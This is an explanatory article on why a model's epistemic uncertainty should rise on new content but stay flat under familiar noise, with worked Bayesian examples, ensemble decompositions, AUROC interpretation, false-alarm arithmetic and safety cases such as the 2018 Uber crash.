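# Why a model's epistemic uncertainty should rise on new content and stay flat under familiar noise

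## What are epistemic uncertainty, new content and nuisance?

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned, and that suitable data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that would remain even if the model had learned everything the input reveals about the answer. Many researchers hold that a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should rise when an input contains something the model never learned about, but not merely because the input is blurred, dim or noisy in ways covered by the training data.

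Suppose a classifier labels each photograph from a wildlife camera at the edge of a wood "fox" or "dog". Its training photographs cover a full year, including foggy mornings. One morning a fox crosses in thick fog, and the classifier gives "fox" a probability of one half. A week later a badger crosses in clear light. The classifier has no badger label, and it again gives "fox" and "dog" a probability of one half each.

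The two outputs are identical but have different causes. The foggy picture lacks the detail needed to settle the question, and adding another thousand foggy photographs to the training set would not restore it. The badger picture is sharp, but the model was never trained on badgers, which a batch of labelled badger photographs would fix. So the person running the camera should accept the uncertainty about the foggy picture (or buy a better camera) and send the badger picture to a human.

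### Doubt without ignorance

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that a given modelling framework treats as irreducible, and stresses that this depends on the framework. A die roll is random for a model that tracks only which face lands up, but a model with enough microscopic information about the throw could predict it. The paper makes an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, where, under standard theory, no richer model would help. The uncertainty caused by the fog also depends on the framework. A heat-sensing camera might tell fox from dog through the fog, but that would be a different input, and the uncertainty remains for a model given only the photograph.

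*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a textbook draft by Valdenegro-Toro (2026), gives everyday examples of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Someone who measures a table several times with a ruler gets slightly different values, and this uncertainty is aleatoric because each new measurement is as noisy as the last. A classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat fails on many cats, and this uncertainty is epistemic because more cat photographs fix the problem.

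In the following example, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. A sender transmits +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the channel adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of known standard deviation σ. The receiver reads 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of +1 are the height at 0.5 of a bell curve centred on +1, divided by the height at 0.5 of one centred on −1, which equals exp(1/σ²).

- With σ = 0.5 the odds are about 55 to 1, so the probability of +1 is 0.98.
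- With σ = 2 the odds are about 1.3 to 1, so the probability of +1 is 0.56.

Entropy turns these probabilities into an amount of uncertainty. For probabilities p(y) over the possible answers y it is H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), in bits. It is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 for an even choice between two. The low-noise reading leaves 0.13 bits and the high-noise reading leaves 0.99, which is close to a coin toss. Yet the receiver knows the rule perfectly in both cases. A million more examples of signals and readings would teach this receiver nothing. (A second reading of the same signal would help, but that is again a richer input and not more learning.)

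### Splitting the total

A real model does not know the rule perfectly. Training leaves a range of parameter settings θ that all fit the data reasonably well, and the posterior is the distribution that says how plausible each setting remains. Each setting gives its own prediction p(y|x,θ) for an input x. Writing E for the average over the posterior, the standard decomposition is

H(E[p(y|x,θ)]) = E[H(p(y|x,θ))] + I(y;θ|x)

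The left side is total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged predictions. The first term on the right is the average of the entropies of the individual predictions, so it measures how uncertain the prediction is under a typical parameter setting. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) explain in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that fixing θ removes the ignorance about θ, so any remaining entropy must be aleatoric. The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, which measures epistemic uncertainty. It is how much we expect learning the true θ to reduce the uncertainty about y, and it is zero when every plausible setting gives the same prediction.

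The receiver who knows σ has only one setting to consider, so all the entropy is aleatoric. A second receiver might not have learned the noise level and, for this reading, give equal weight to σ = 0.5 and σ = 2. Its averaged probability of +1 is 0.77, with an entropy of 0.77 bits, while the two separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.56 bits. The remaining 0.21 bits are epistemic and would vanish if someone told the receiver what σ was. They come from not knowing how noisy the channel is, and the noise itself adds nothing to them.

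(For models that predict a number instead of a class, variance can play the part of entropy. The average of the predicted variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the predicted means is the epistemic part.)

A large neural network has too many plausible settings to average over, so practitioners use a sample of them. The most common method is a deep ensemble, in which several networks are trained separately on the same task and their disagreement is used to estimate the spread of the posterior. The total uncertainty is the entropy of their averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of their individual entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference. That difference measures disagreement because it equals the average divergence of each network's prediction from the averaged prediction. The following example uses invented figures for four networks behind the wildlife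 camera.

| Photograph | Probability of "fox" from each network | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox in familiar fog | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Badger, networks disagree | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Badger, networks agree | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same averaged prediction, and only the split distinguishes them. In the bottom row, all four networks happen to extend what they learned about foxes to badgers in the same way, so the ensemble reports no epistemic uncertainty about an animal that was never in the training set. Agreement among the networks therefore doesn't prove that they have learned about an input, even though disagreement is evidence that they haven't.

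The estimate is also coarse. Wimmer and colleagues say deep ensembles usually have five to ten networks, because each one takes a lot of compute to train. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, point out that the disagreement among M networks cannot exceed log M, whatever the input. For five networks that limit is about 2.3 bits, so in a task with many classes, a strange input and a very strange one can get nearly the same score. Both groups also doubt that such estimates cleanly separate the two uncertainties.

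### What counts as content depends on the task

Content means the features of an input that determine the right answer to the task. A nuisance is a feature that changes the input but not the right answer. For the wildlife camera, the shape of the muzzle is content, while fog, the time of day and the side of the frame the animal appears on are nuisances.

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a nuisance statistically, as any random variable n that affects the input x but carries no information about the answer y, so that I(y;n) = 0. The paper proves that when the answers form a discrete set, the answer and some nuisance independent of it together determine the input completely, so that x = f(y,n) for a fixed function f.

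The formal definition of nuisance is stricter than the ordinary sense of the word. Suppose the foxes in this wood mostly come out on foggy mornings and the dogs mostly at noon. Fog then carries information about which animal is in a photograph, so the formula no longer counts it as a nuisance, even though fog doesn't change the animal. The ordinary sense is better for judging an uncertainty measure, because a coincidence in one year's photographs may not hold the next year.

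A nuisance in either sense can still be harmful. Fog doesn't change the right answer, but it can hide it and so raise aleatoric uncertainty. Nuisances that degrade the input in this way, such as blur, sensor noise or heavy image compression, are called corruptions. Moving the fox from the left of the frame to the right is also a nuisance, but it removes no detail.

Whether a feature is content or nuisance depends on the task and can't be determined from the pixels alone. Soatto and Chiuso (2014), in *Visual Representations*, list the characteristics of the sensor, viewpoint, partial occlusion and illumination as things that may be nuisances "depending on the task". The background of a bird photograph is a nuisance for someone naming the species, but for someone mapping habitats it is the content and the bird is a nuisance. If the same wildlife camera fed a fog-warning service, fog would be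 the content and the animals would be a nuisance. The task therefore has to be specified, in practice by the training labels, before it makes sense to ask that uncertainty follow content and ignore nuisance.

A nuisance is familiar to a model if it varied in that model's training data over the range the model now encounters. It is unfamiliar if its kind or strength was absent from that data. For example, fog twice as thick as any in the training year is unfamiliar, even though the training data included thinner fog.

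### Two ways to leave the training data

Researchers distinguish two ways in which the inputs a model meets in use can differ from its training data. A semantic shift introduces content absent from training, such as a new class of object. A covariate shift changes the inputs but not the right answers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, illustrate semantic shift with a cat-and-dog classifier that is given a picture of an airplane, which it cannot label correctly. Their examples of covariate shift include noise, a move from handwritten to typed characters, and cartoons in place of photographs. The badger is a semantic shift, while a crack across the camera's lens is a covariate shift if no training photograph had one.

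Both shifts fall under out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of flagging inputs that do not come from the distribution the model was trained on, which is one reason results in the field can be hard to interpret. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, plot the two shifts on separate axes and criticise the standard large-scale tests for combining them. A common test takes a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled object photographs, and shows it pictures from Places, a collection of scenes. The classes and the look of the images both change, so a high score does not show which change the detector picked up.

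The vocabulary is not settled either. Valdenegro-Toro uses "feature shift" as another name for covariate shift and includes the arrival of new classes in it. In Wang and colleagues' formal definition of semantic shift, the distribution of inputs stays fixed and only the answers change, so the definition does not cover a badger that looks unlike anything in the training set.

An uncertainty measure also serves a different purpose under each shift. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) studies when a robot should act on its own predictions. In that study, the measure should still rank which predictions are reliable enough to use when inputs from known classes are corrupted, and it should flag an input from a new class as belonging to none of the known ones.

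### The requirement

Valdenegro-Toro states the usual expectation that epistemic uncertainty should be close to zero inside the training set and high outside it. But an input can be outside because of its content or because of its nuisance, and the two need separate treatment. Each can be inside or outside the training set, which gives four cases.

| | Familiar nuisance (fog like that of the training year) | Unfamiliar nuisance (a cracked lens) |
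|---|---|---|
| **Known content** (fox) | Epistemic uncertainty stays flat | Open |
| **New content** (badger) | Epistemic uncertainty rises | Epistemic uncertainty rises |

Let U(x) be the epistemic uncertainty for input x, and let f(c,n) be the picture that content c and nuisance n produce. "Flat" means that U(f(c,n)) is about equal to U(f(c,n′)) whenever c is known and both n and n′ lie within the training range. "Rises" means that U(f(c*,n)) is greater than U(f(c,n)) when c* is new and c is known.

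The table covers only epistemic uncertainty. Total uncertainty about the foggy fox should rise, perhaps a great deal, because the aleatoric part rises. The bottom row applies only if the new content is visible. If the fog is so thick that a badger and a fox produce the same grey rectangle, no score computed from the picture can tell them apart, so it would be unreasonable to expect epistemic uncertainty to rise.

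The top right cell is open because researchers disagree about what should happen there. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) treats a rise in epistemic uncertainty under added noise as a success, while *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026) treats steady uncertainty under blur as a strength.

### Reading an AUROC

Most experiments on these questions report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold on a score varies. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives that this area is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Suppose three badger photographs, the positives, get uncertainty scores of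 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two fox photographs, the negatives, get 0.5 and 0.2. The badger scores higher in five of the six badger–fox pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

A perfect ordering gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, the 0.5 holds whatever the proportion of positives, which is not true of every rival measure. A value below 0.5 means positives tend to score lower than negatives. At 0, the score separates the two groups perfectly but with the sign reversed, as *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) explains. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gap between them. If every badger scored 0.002 and every fox 0.001, the AUROC would still be 1.

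The best AUROC depends on the cell of the table. Under the requirement, it should be near 1 with badgers as positives and foxes as negatives, but near 0.5 with foxes in familiar fog as positives and foxes in clear air as negatives, because a score that stays flat under familiar fog can't separate the two. There is no agreed target for known content under an unfamiliar nuisance, so it is unclear whether a high AUROC there is good or bad. In one test in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025), for example, the epistemic score separated corrupted images of handwritten digits from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.934, using models that had seen no corruptions in training.

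## Why would an ideal reasoner's uncertainty follow content and ignore familiar noise?

The usual argument for the requirement is that if suitable data would remove epistemic uncertainty, the amount at a given input should match how much the model still has to learn there. The wildlife classifier has very little left to learn about foxes in ordinary fog but everything to learn about badgers.

An ideal reasoner here starts from a prior (a distribution over parameter settings, chosen before seeing any data), considers a family of models that includes the true one, and updates exactly by Bayes' rule. Large neural networks can't do this, but a small linear model can, so we can check the argument numerically.

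### What one more example is worth

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove a result that makes the argument precise. Take a test input x with unknown answer Y, and suppose someone labels another input x′ and so reveals its answer Y′. If mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, the expected fall at x is

I(Y;θ|x) − E[I(Y;θ|x,x′,Y′)] = I(Y;Y′|x,x′)

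where every term also takes the existing training data as given. The right side is how much the answer at x′ would reveal about the answer at x. It can't be negative, so on average another labelled example either lowers the epistemic uncertainty or leaves it alone, although a particular example can raise it. The proof assumes that the two answers are independent for anyone who knows θ.

Once a model has learned how foxes look in fog, the label on one foggy fox gives it almost no new information about the next, so there is little uncertainty for the label to remove. But the first labelled badger gives the model a lot of information about the second.

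### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts an animal's shoulder height, measured from the average, using three numbers taken from a photograph:

- x₁ is content: a muzzle measurement that is +1 or −1 in the training data.
- x₂ is a nuisance: a background pixel that sensor noise pushes up (+1) or down (−1) in the training data.
- x₃ is new content: it is 1 for an animal with a badger's striped face and 0 otherwise. It is 0 throughout the training data.

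The model is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + noise. The noise has variance 1 for every input, and this is the aleatoric part. Each weight has an independent bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance 1. In the 100 training examples, x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and each is +1 half the time.

*Regression*, a textbook chapter on Gaussian process models, derives the posterior for models of this kind. Here the posterior covariance of the weights is Σ = (I + XᵀX)⁻¹, where each row of X is a training example. XᵀX is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the sums of squares of the columns of X, which are 100, 100 and 0. The posterior variance is therefore 1/101 for w₁ and w₂, far below the prior variance of 1, and it is still 1 for w₃.

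The epistemic variance of the prediction at x is xᵀΣx, which here equals x₁²/101 + x₂²/101 + x₃².

- Clean input with known content, (1,0,0): 1/101 = 0.0099
- Familiar noise, (1,1,0): 2/101 = 0.0198
- New content, (1,0,1): 1/101 + 1 = 1.0099
- Noise ten times stronger than in training, (1,10,0): 101/101 = 1.0

In the same model, one more labelled example of an input lowers the variance at that input from s to s/(1+s). For familiar noise, the variance falls from 0.0198 to 0.0194. For new content, it falls from 1.0099 to 0.5025, a drop about 1,300 times as large. A hundred labelled badgers would lower the variance from 1.0099 to 0.0099.

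### How flat is flat?

Familiar noise doubles the epistemic variance in this example, so "flat" can only mean that the rise is negligible. The rise is 0.0099, compared with an aleatoric variance of 1 and a rise of 1 for new content. With 10,000 training examples, the epistemic variance shrinks to 0.0001 for clean input and 0.0002 for noisy input, but is still 1.0001 for new content.

This complicates the use of AUROC, which doesn't depend on the size of a gap and so would be a perfect 1 for noisy against clean inputs here. An AUROC near 0.5 is good evidence of flatness, but a high AUROC doesn't rule out flatness unless the gap is also large.

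Noise is also familiar only within a limited range of sizes. In training, the background pixel moved by 1, and the model has estimated w₂ to within a standard deviation of about 0.1. A disturbance ten times larger multiplies the effect of that small error by ten and its variance by a hundred, which makes the model almost as uncertain about a known kind of noise as about a badger. *Regression* notes that predictive uncertainty in a linear model grows with the size of the input. This applies to content as well, so a muzzle measurement of 10 gives a variance of 0.99.

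The range covers combinations of features as well as single ones. Suppose x₂ had equalled x₁ in all 100 training examples, as if every fox came with one sort of noise and every dog with the other. The data would then constrain the sum w₁ + w₂ but not the difference w₁ − w₂. The input (1,1,0) would have a variance of 0.01 and the input (1,−1,0) a variance of 2, even though each of that input's individual values appears many times in the training data. Similarly, a model that has seen fog only with foxes hasn't learned how fog affects dogs, so the argument depends on the assumption that content and nuisance are uncorrelated.

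### When training never varied the nuisance

If we retrain the model on 100 examples in which the background pixel is always 0, the posterior variance of w₂ stays at its prior value of 1. The noisy input (1,1,0) then gets an epistemic variance of 1/101 + 1 = 1.0099, the same as new content.

The match follows from the formula for Σ, which contains the training inputs but not the training answers. The model has no label marking x₂ as a nuisance and x₃ as content, and neither feature varied in training, so it is equally uncertain about both. Even in the first version of the example, w₁ and w₂ had equal variances, so the uncertainty stayed flat because the noise was familiar, not because it was noise. Valdenegro-Toro likewise lists both missing classes and gaps in the variety of inputs within a known class as causes of high epistemic uncertainty.

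Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, give the general form of this result. If all the training inputs lie in a subspace, the posterior equals the prior in every direction that leaves it. Moving a test input by v in such a direction adds vᵀΣ₀v to the variance, where Σ₀ is the prior covariance. If the prior has mean zero, the prediction itself doesn't move. (They find a related effect in neural networks, where the predictions do suffer.)

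The data give no reason to treat the two features differently, so any difference has to come from prior knowledge. For example, an engineer who knows the camera might judge that the background pixel can hardly matter and give w₂ a prior variance of 0.01. A less selective approach gives a small prior variance to every feature that never varied in the data. Izmailov and colleagues propose roughly this kind of prior for the first layer of a neural network, to keep its predictions accurate on corrupted inputs.

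| Training data and prior | Noise, (1,1,0) | Noise ten times stronger, (1,10,0) | New content, (1,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel varied, all prior variances 1 | 0.0198 | 1.0000 | 1.0099 |
| Pixel always 0, all prior variances 1 | 1.0099 | 100.0099 | 1.0099 |
| Pixel always 0, prior variance 0.01 for w₂ | 0.0199 | 1.0099 | 1.0099 |
| Pixel always 0, prior variance 0.01 for w₂ and w₃ | 0.0199 | 1.0099 | 0.0199 |

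The engineer's prior has almost the same effect as the 100 noisy training examples. The blanket prior also keeps uncertainty low under the noise, but it makes the model treat the badger as familiar. If the engineer is wrong and the pixel does matter, the model will be confident and mistaken, with no data to correct it.

Looking at which inputs vary most doesn't solve the problem either. Izmailov and colleagues consider handwritten digits on many kinds of wallpaper, where the wallpaper could account for most of the variation. A prior based on that variation might restrict the features that identify the digit more tightly than those that describe the background.

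### Which data would remove the uncertainty?

The badger example shows a gap in the reducibility argument. A million more photographs of foxes and dogs would leave the uncertainty about w₃ unchanged, because x₃ would still be 0 in all of them. If epistemic uncertainty were only the uncertainty that more training data of the same kind removes, almost none of the uncertainty about the badger would count as epistemic.

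Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In the proof, every training example comes from region A, where the labels are fair coin tosses. In region B, the label equals a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The mutual information between the hidden bit and a label in region B is one bit, so by the standard measure all the uncertainty there is epistemic. More examples from region A never reduce that uncertainty, but a single label from region B removes it. Young concludes that no classification can define epistemic uncertainty both as mutual information and as the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data.

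Young addresses this by specifying which data would reduce the uncertainty. Sample-reducible uncertainty falls with more data from the same source, while mechanism-reducible uncertainty falls only with data from a different source. Of the badger's variance of 1.0099, 0.0099 is sample-reducible and 1 is mechanism-reducible. The reducibility argument therefore still holds if "suitable data" includes data from outside the training distribution. A high score for a badger is also no reason to collect more photographs of the usual animals.

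In practice the two kinds are less clearly separated, since the ordinary training data may occasionally include a badger. Young also analyses a version with noisy labels in which a share η of the n training examples comes from region B. At least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty then remains as long as nη is below one half. If one photograph in 10,000 showed a badger, at least a quarter would remain after training on fewer than 5,000 photographs.

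Young also shows that ordinary training data can sometimes increase epistemic uncertainty. This does not contradict the theorem of Fellaji and colleagues, because Young's example does not meet the theorem's assumption that answers are independent once the hidden quantity is known. In the example, the hidden quantity is only which of two families the true function belongs to. Someone who knew the family would still not know the function, so one answer would still carry information about another.

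*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) starts from a decision instead. It defines uncertainty as the loss a model expects, by its own beliefs, from its best available action. The reducible part is the amount by which new data is expected to lower that loss. For squared error this uncertainty is the variance, and for logarithmic loss it is the entropy. The paper treats mutual information as only an estimate of the long-run reduction, and sometimes a very bad one. It also lists as misleading the common claim that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data. Uncertainty does rise that way in the linear example, but this is because the prior leaves w₃ free.

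### A model that cannot represent the truth

The worked example also assumed that the model could represent the true rule. If we remove w₃, so that a striped face can't affect the prediction, the epistemic variance for the badger drops from 1.0099 to 0.0099. This happens without any new data on badgers, because the model no longer has the parameter that was uncertain. Fellaji and colleagues make it a second principle that, given the same data, a more expressive model should have more epistemic uncertainty.

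A model that is too simple can also go wrong on noise that is common in its training data. Suppose the camera stores half its pictures as negatives, which flips the sign of the muzzle measurement, and let x₂ now record whether a picture is normal (+1) or negative (−1). This is a familiar nuisance that changes the picture but not the animal. If the animal's true height is +1 or −1 according to its real muzzle, the right answer is x₁x₂, a product that no weighted sum can reproduce. The fitted weights and every prediction end up near zero, so the error is about 1. Yet the epistemic variance is still 0.0198, a standard deviation of 0.14. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.014 and the error stays the same.

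The course notes *Gaussian processes* also warn that Bayesian linear regression is often too certain when the model is too simple. *DEUP* (2021) observes that a learner that relies only on the variance of its posterior predictions "can be confidently wrong".

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example in which the posterior concentrates on a bad model. The only probabilities allowed are 0.2 and 0.8, and the true one is neither. With a fair coin, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an ordinary result for 100 tosses, the odds are about a million to one. Almost no epistemic uncertainty remains, even though the two candidates are equally wrong.

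Whether this kind of error should count as epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the definition. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) describes ignoring this error as the most common approach, and also describes an approach that includes it. Haußmann and colleagues include it as a part of epistemic uncertainty that remains even with infinite data and shrinks only when someone improves the family of models. On their view, the error on the negatives is epistemic uncertainty that the posterior variance does not capture.

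### Noise that erases the content

In the linear example, noise never hides the muzzle, and the aleatoric variance is 1 for every input. But fog can hide the animal, and then the aleatoric part of the uncertainty should rise.

Suppose the fog is so thick that every photograph is the same grey rectangle, and let θ be the share that contain a fox, with the rest containing a dog. Before seeing any, a model might treat every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Its total uncertainty about which animal is in the next photograph is then 1 bit, of which 0.72 bits are aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. After 1,000 labelled photographs, half of them of foxes, the total is still 1 bit because the model still can't tell which animal is there, but the epistemic part has shrunk to 0.0007 bits because the model has learned that θ is close to one half.

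Fog like this becomes familiar only after a model has seen enough labelled examples. A model that has seen only a few grey rectangles still has some epistemic uncertainty about them.

### Posterior risk and rival definitions

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, offer a definition that covers both missing data and a poor model. They imagine a reference posterior, which is the distribution over true functions that a correct prior and the training data leave plausible. Posterior risk is the average loss, over those functions and their noise, of the predictor actually in use:

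R(x) = E_F E_Y[ℓ(â(x),Y)]

Here F is a function drawn from the reference posterior, Y is an answer that F and its noise produce at x, â(x) is the prediction and ℓ is the loss. For squared error this splits into three parts:

posterior risk = noise variance + variance of the plausible functions + (their mean − the prediction)²

The noise variance is aleatoric and the rest is epistemic. Wizgall and colleagues call the last term the deployment gap. An ideal reasoner predicts the mean of the plausible functions, so its deployment gap is zero and the figures in the worked example remain correct.

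The result changes for the camera that stores negatives. Here the reference posterior includes a fourth weight, for the product x₁x₂, with the same prior as the others. After 100 examples, the variance of the plausible functions at (1,1,0) is 3/101, or about 0.03. Their mean is about 0.99 (ignoring chance variation in the labels), while the linear model predicts about 0, so the deployment gap is 0.98. The epistemic part is 1.01, as high as for the badger. Under this definition, epistemic uncertainty stays flat under noise only if the training data includes that noise and the model has learned to handle it.

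Another family of definitions compares the prediction with the true function. Wizgall and colleagues object that a lucky guess can make such a measure too low. The linear model's best guess for w₃ is 0. If striped faces have no effect on height, that guess is right and the measure gives the badger almost no epistemic uncertainty, even though the training data contain no evidence about the effect. Uncertainty would then rise on new content only when the model guesses badly.

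A deployed model also can't compute any measure that refers to the truth. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) derive several existing measures from a single expected loss with three parts: disagreement among the model's predictions, their average entropy, and a "grounding" term for the distance between model and reality. The model's own outputs determine the disagreement and the entropy, but computing the grounding term generally requires knowing the truth.

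Wizgall and colleagues measured how far existing methods fall short of their definition. They tested 17 methods on 13 real tabular datasets, using artificially generated answers so that they knew the reference posterior. The average rank correlation between a method's epistemic estimates and the epistemic part of posterior risk ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Every method's estimates matched the variance of the plausible functions more closely, so a low score from such a method is weak evidence that the model handles familiar noise well.

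## What goes wrong in safety-critical use when uncertainty follows noise instead?

A poor uncertainty estimate does harm when someone acts on it. Noise and ignorance call for different actions, so a score that rises for both will often lead to the wrong one.

### Matching the action to the cause

When noise hides the answer, it makes sense to measure again, slow down until a better measurement arrives, or accept a vaguer answer such as "some animal". The smartphone app in *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* checks whether each photograph is sharp and centred before a network classifies it. The dermatologists who check the network's classification can also ask the user for another picture.

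A second photograph of the badger doesn't help, because the animal will be just as sharp and just as unfamiliar. In this case the system should refuse to answer or hand the image to a person, and its developers should collect labelled examples. Handing a person a picture of thick fog mostly wastes their time, because they can't see the animal either.

*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) describes the usual rule for acting on an epistemic score u(x), called reject-or-classify. If u(x) is below a threshold θ, the system names the most probable known class. Otherwise, it declares that the input belongs to no known class. The paper's example is a classifier for cows and camels, which should reject a screwdriver but not a blurry cow. If blur raises u(x) above θ, the system declares that the blurry cow is neither a cow nor a camel.

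In practice, a single uncertainty score often rises for both new content and noise. In *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a model on photographs of the retina in nine categories. A standard network always picks one of the nine, and in their examples it assigned high probability to wrong labels for diseases it hadn't been trained on. Their model adds an uncertainty score, which exceeded its threshold for 87% and 82% of the images in two collections of untrained conditions, and for 89% of low-quality images. They count both results as successes because a specialist then checks the image. But a clinic would do better to retake a bad photograph while the patient is still there, and staff can't tell from this score whether the problem is the photograph or an unfamiliar disease.

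*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (2026), a review of AI for joint replacement, lists image-quality checks and out-of-domain detection as separate controls. It also recommends that developers define in advance where a doubtful case goes.

### The alarm arithmetic

Suppose two monitors check the same 10,000 inputs, of which 9,490 are clean, 500 carry familiar noise and 10 show new content. Both flag 0.1% of the clean inputs and 90% of the new ones, but one flags 60% of the noisy inputs and the other flags 2%. The table compares the two.

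| | Inputs | Alarms if it flags 60% of noisy inputs | Alarms if it flags 2% of noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9,490 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Familiar noise | 500 | 300 | 10 |
| New content | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 318.5 | 28.5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | | 3% | 32% |

Both monitors catch 9 of the 10 new inputs. The worse one flags only 3.1% of the inputs with known content, but those inputs outnumber the new ones by 999 to 1.

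Noise also tends to come in bouts. On a foggy day, half of the 10,000 inputs might be noisy. The first monitor would then raise about 3,014 alarms, 0.3% of them correct, while the second would raise about 114, 8% of them correct.

The same figures apply to collecting training data. Developers who label 28 randomly chosen alarms from the first monitor can expect to find less than one example of new content, but they find nine if they label all 28 or so of the second monitor's alarms.

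A common way of choosing the threshold makes things worse. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz report that developers often set θ so that 5% of ordinary validation inputs exceed it. In this example, that would cause about 500 false alarms. Even if the monitor still caught nine of the ten new inputs, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

Hospital data give similar proportions. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on a deployed model that outlines the liver in CT scans. Reviewers judged 13 of 400 outlines unacceptable. A monitor based on disagreement among five networks caught 10 of the 13, but its specificity of 0.63 implies about 143 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms were right. The best monitor measured how closely the surfaces of the five networks' outlines matched, with a tolerance of 2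 millimetres. It caught all 13 with about 46 false alarms, so about 22% of its alarms were right. The study counted bad outlines rather than content missing from the model's training, and it doesn't establish how many of the false alarms came from noise.

### What people do about false alarms

An operator who is tired of 300 false alarms can raise the threshold. Suppose that the scores of noisy inputs and of new content follow bell curves of equal width. If the operator of the first monitor raises the threshold until only 2% of noisy inputs exceed it, only 15% of new content will exceed it. The number of alarms falls from about 318 to about 12, but the monitor now misses eight or nine of the ten new inputs. No threshold can make up for the first monitor's weaker separation of new content from familiar noise, which under the same assumption has an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.99 for the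 second monitor.

Operators can also start ignoring warnings. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) describes a widely used model from the health-records company Epic that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In independent tests in real clinics, the model had poor sensitivity and raised so many false alerts that it caused what the review calls "massive alert fatigue". The review attributes these failures to training on tidy historical data that didn't resemble live records. The comparison is indirect because the alerts were about patients, not the model's own uncertainty, but frequent false alarms give people a reason to ignore either kind of warning.

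Setting the threshold very low to avoid misses produces many false positives. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) cites studies in which systems reached a sensitivity above 99% but a specificity of only 28% to 67%, meaning they wrongly flagged between a third and nearly three quarters of normal X-rays. The article warns that these false positives may bias the people who read the images and lead to unnecessary investigations.

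### When the system gives no warning

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the accident report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds, the system labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, switching several times between the first two. Each time the label changed, the system ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It therefore treated her as stationary or as travelling along the neighbouring lane, and did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

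The unstable labels were evidence that the system could not identify what was in front of it, yet it reported no fault during the trip. Its rule for unknown objects also made it less cautious, because it treated them as stationary and did not count them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

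Once the system detected an emergency, it held back from braking for one second to check the hazard and give the human operator time to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at about 40 mph.

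The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators, so we can't conclude from the crash that a better uncertainty measure would have saved the pedestrian. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

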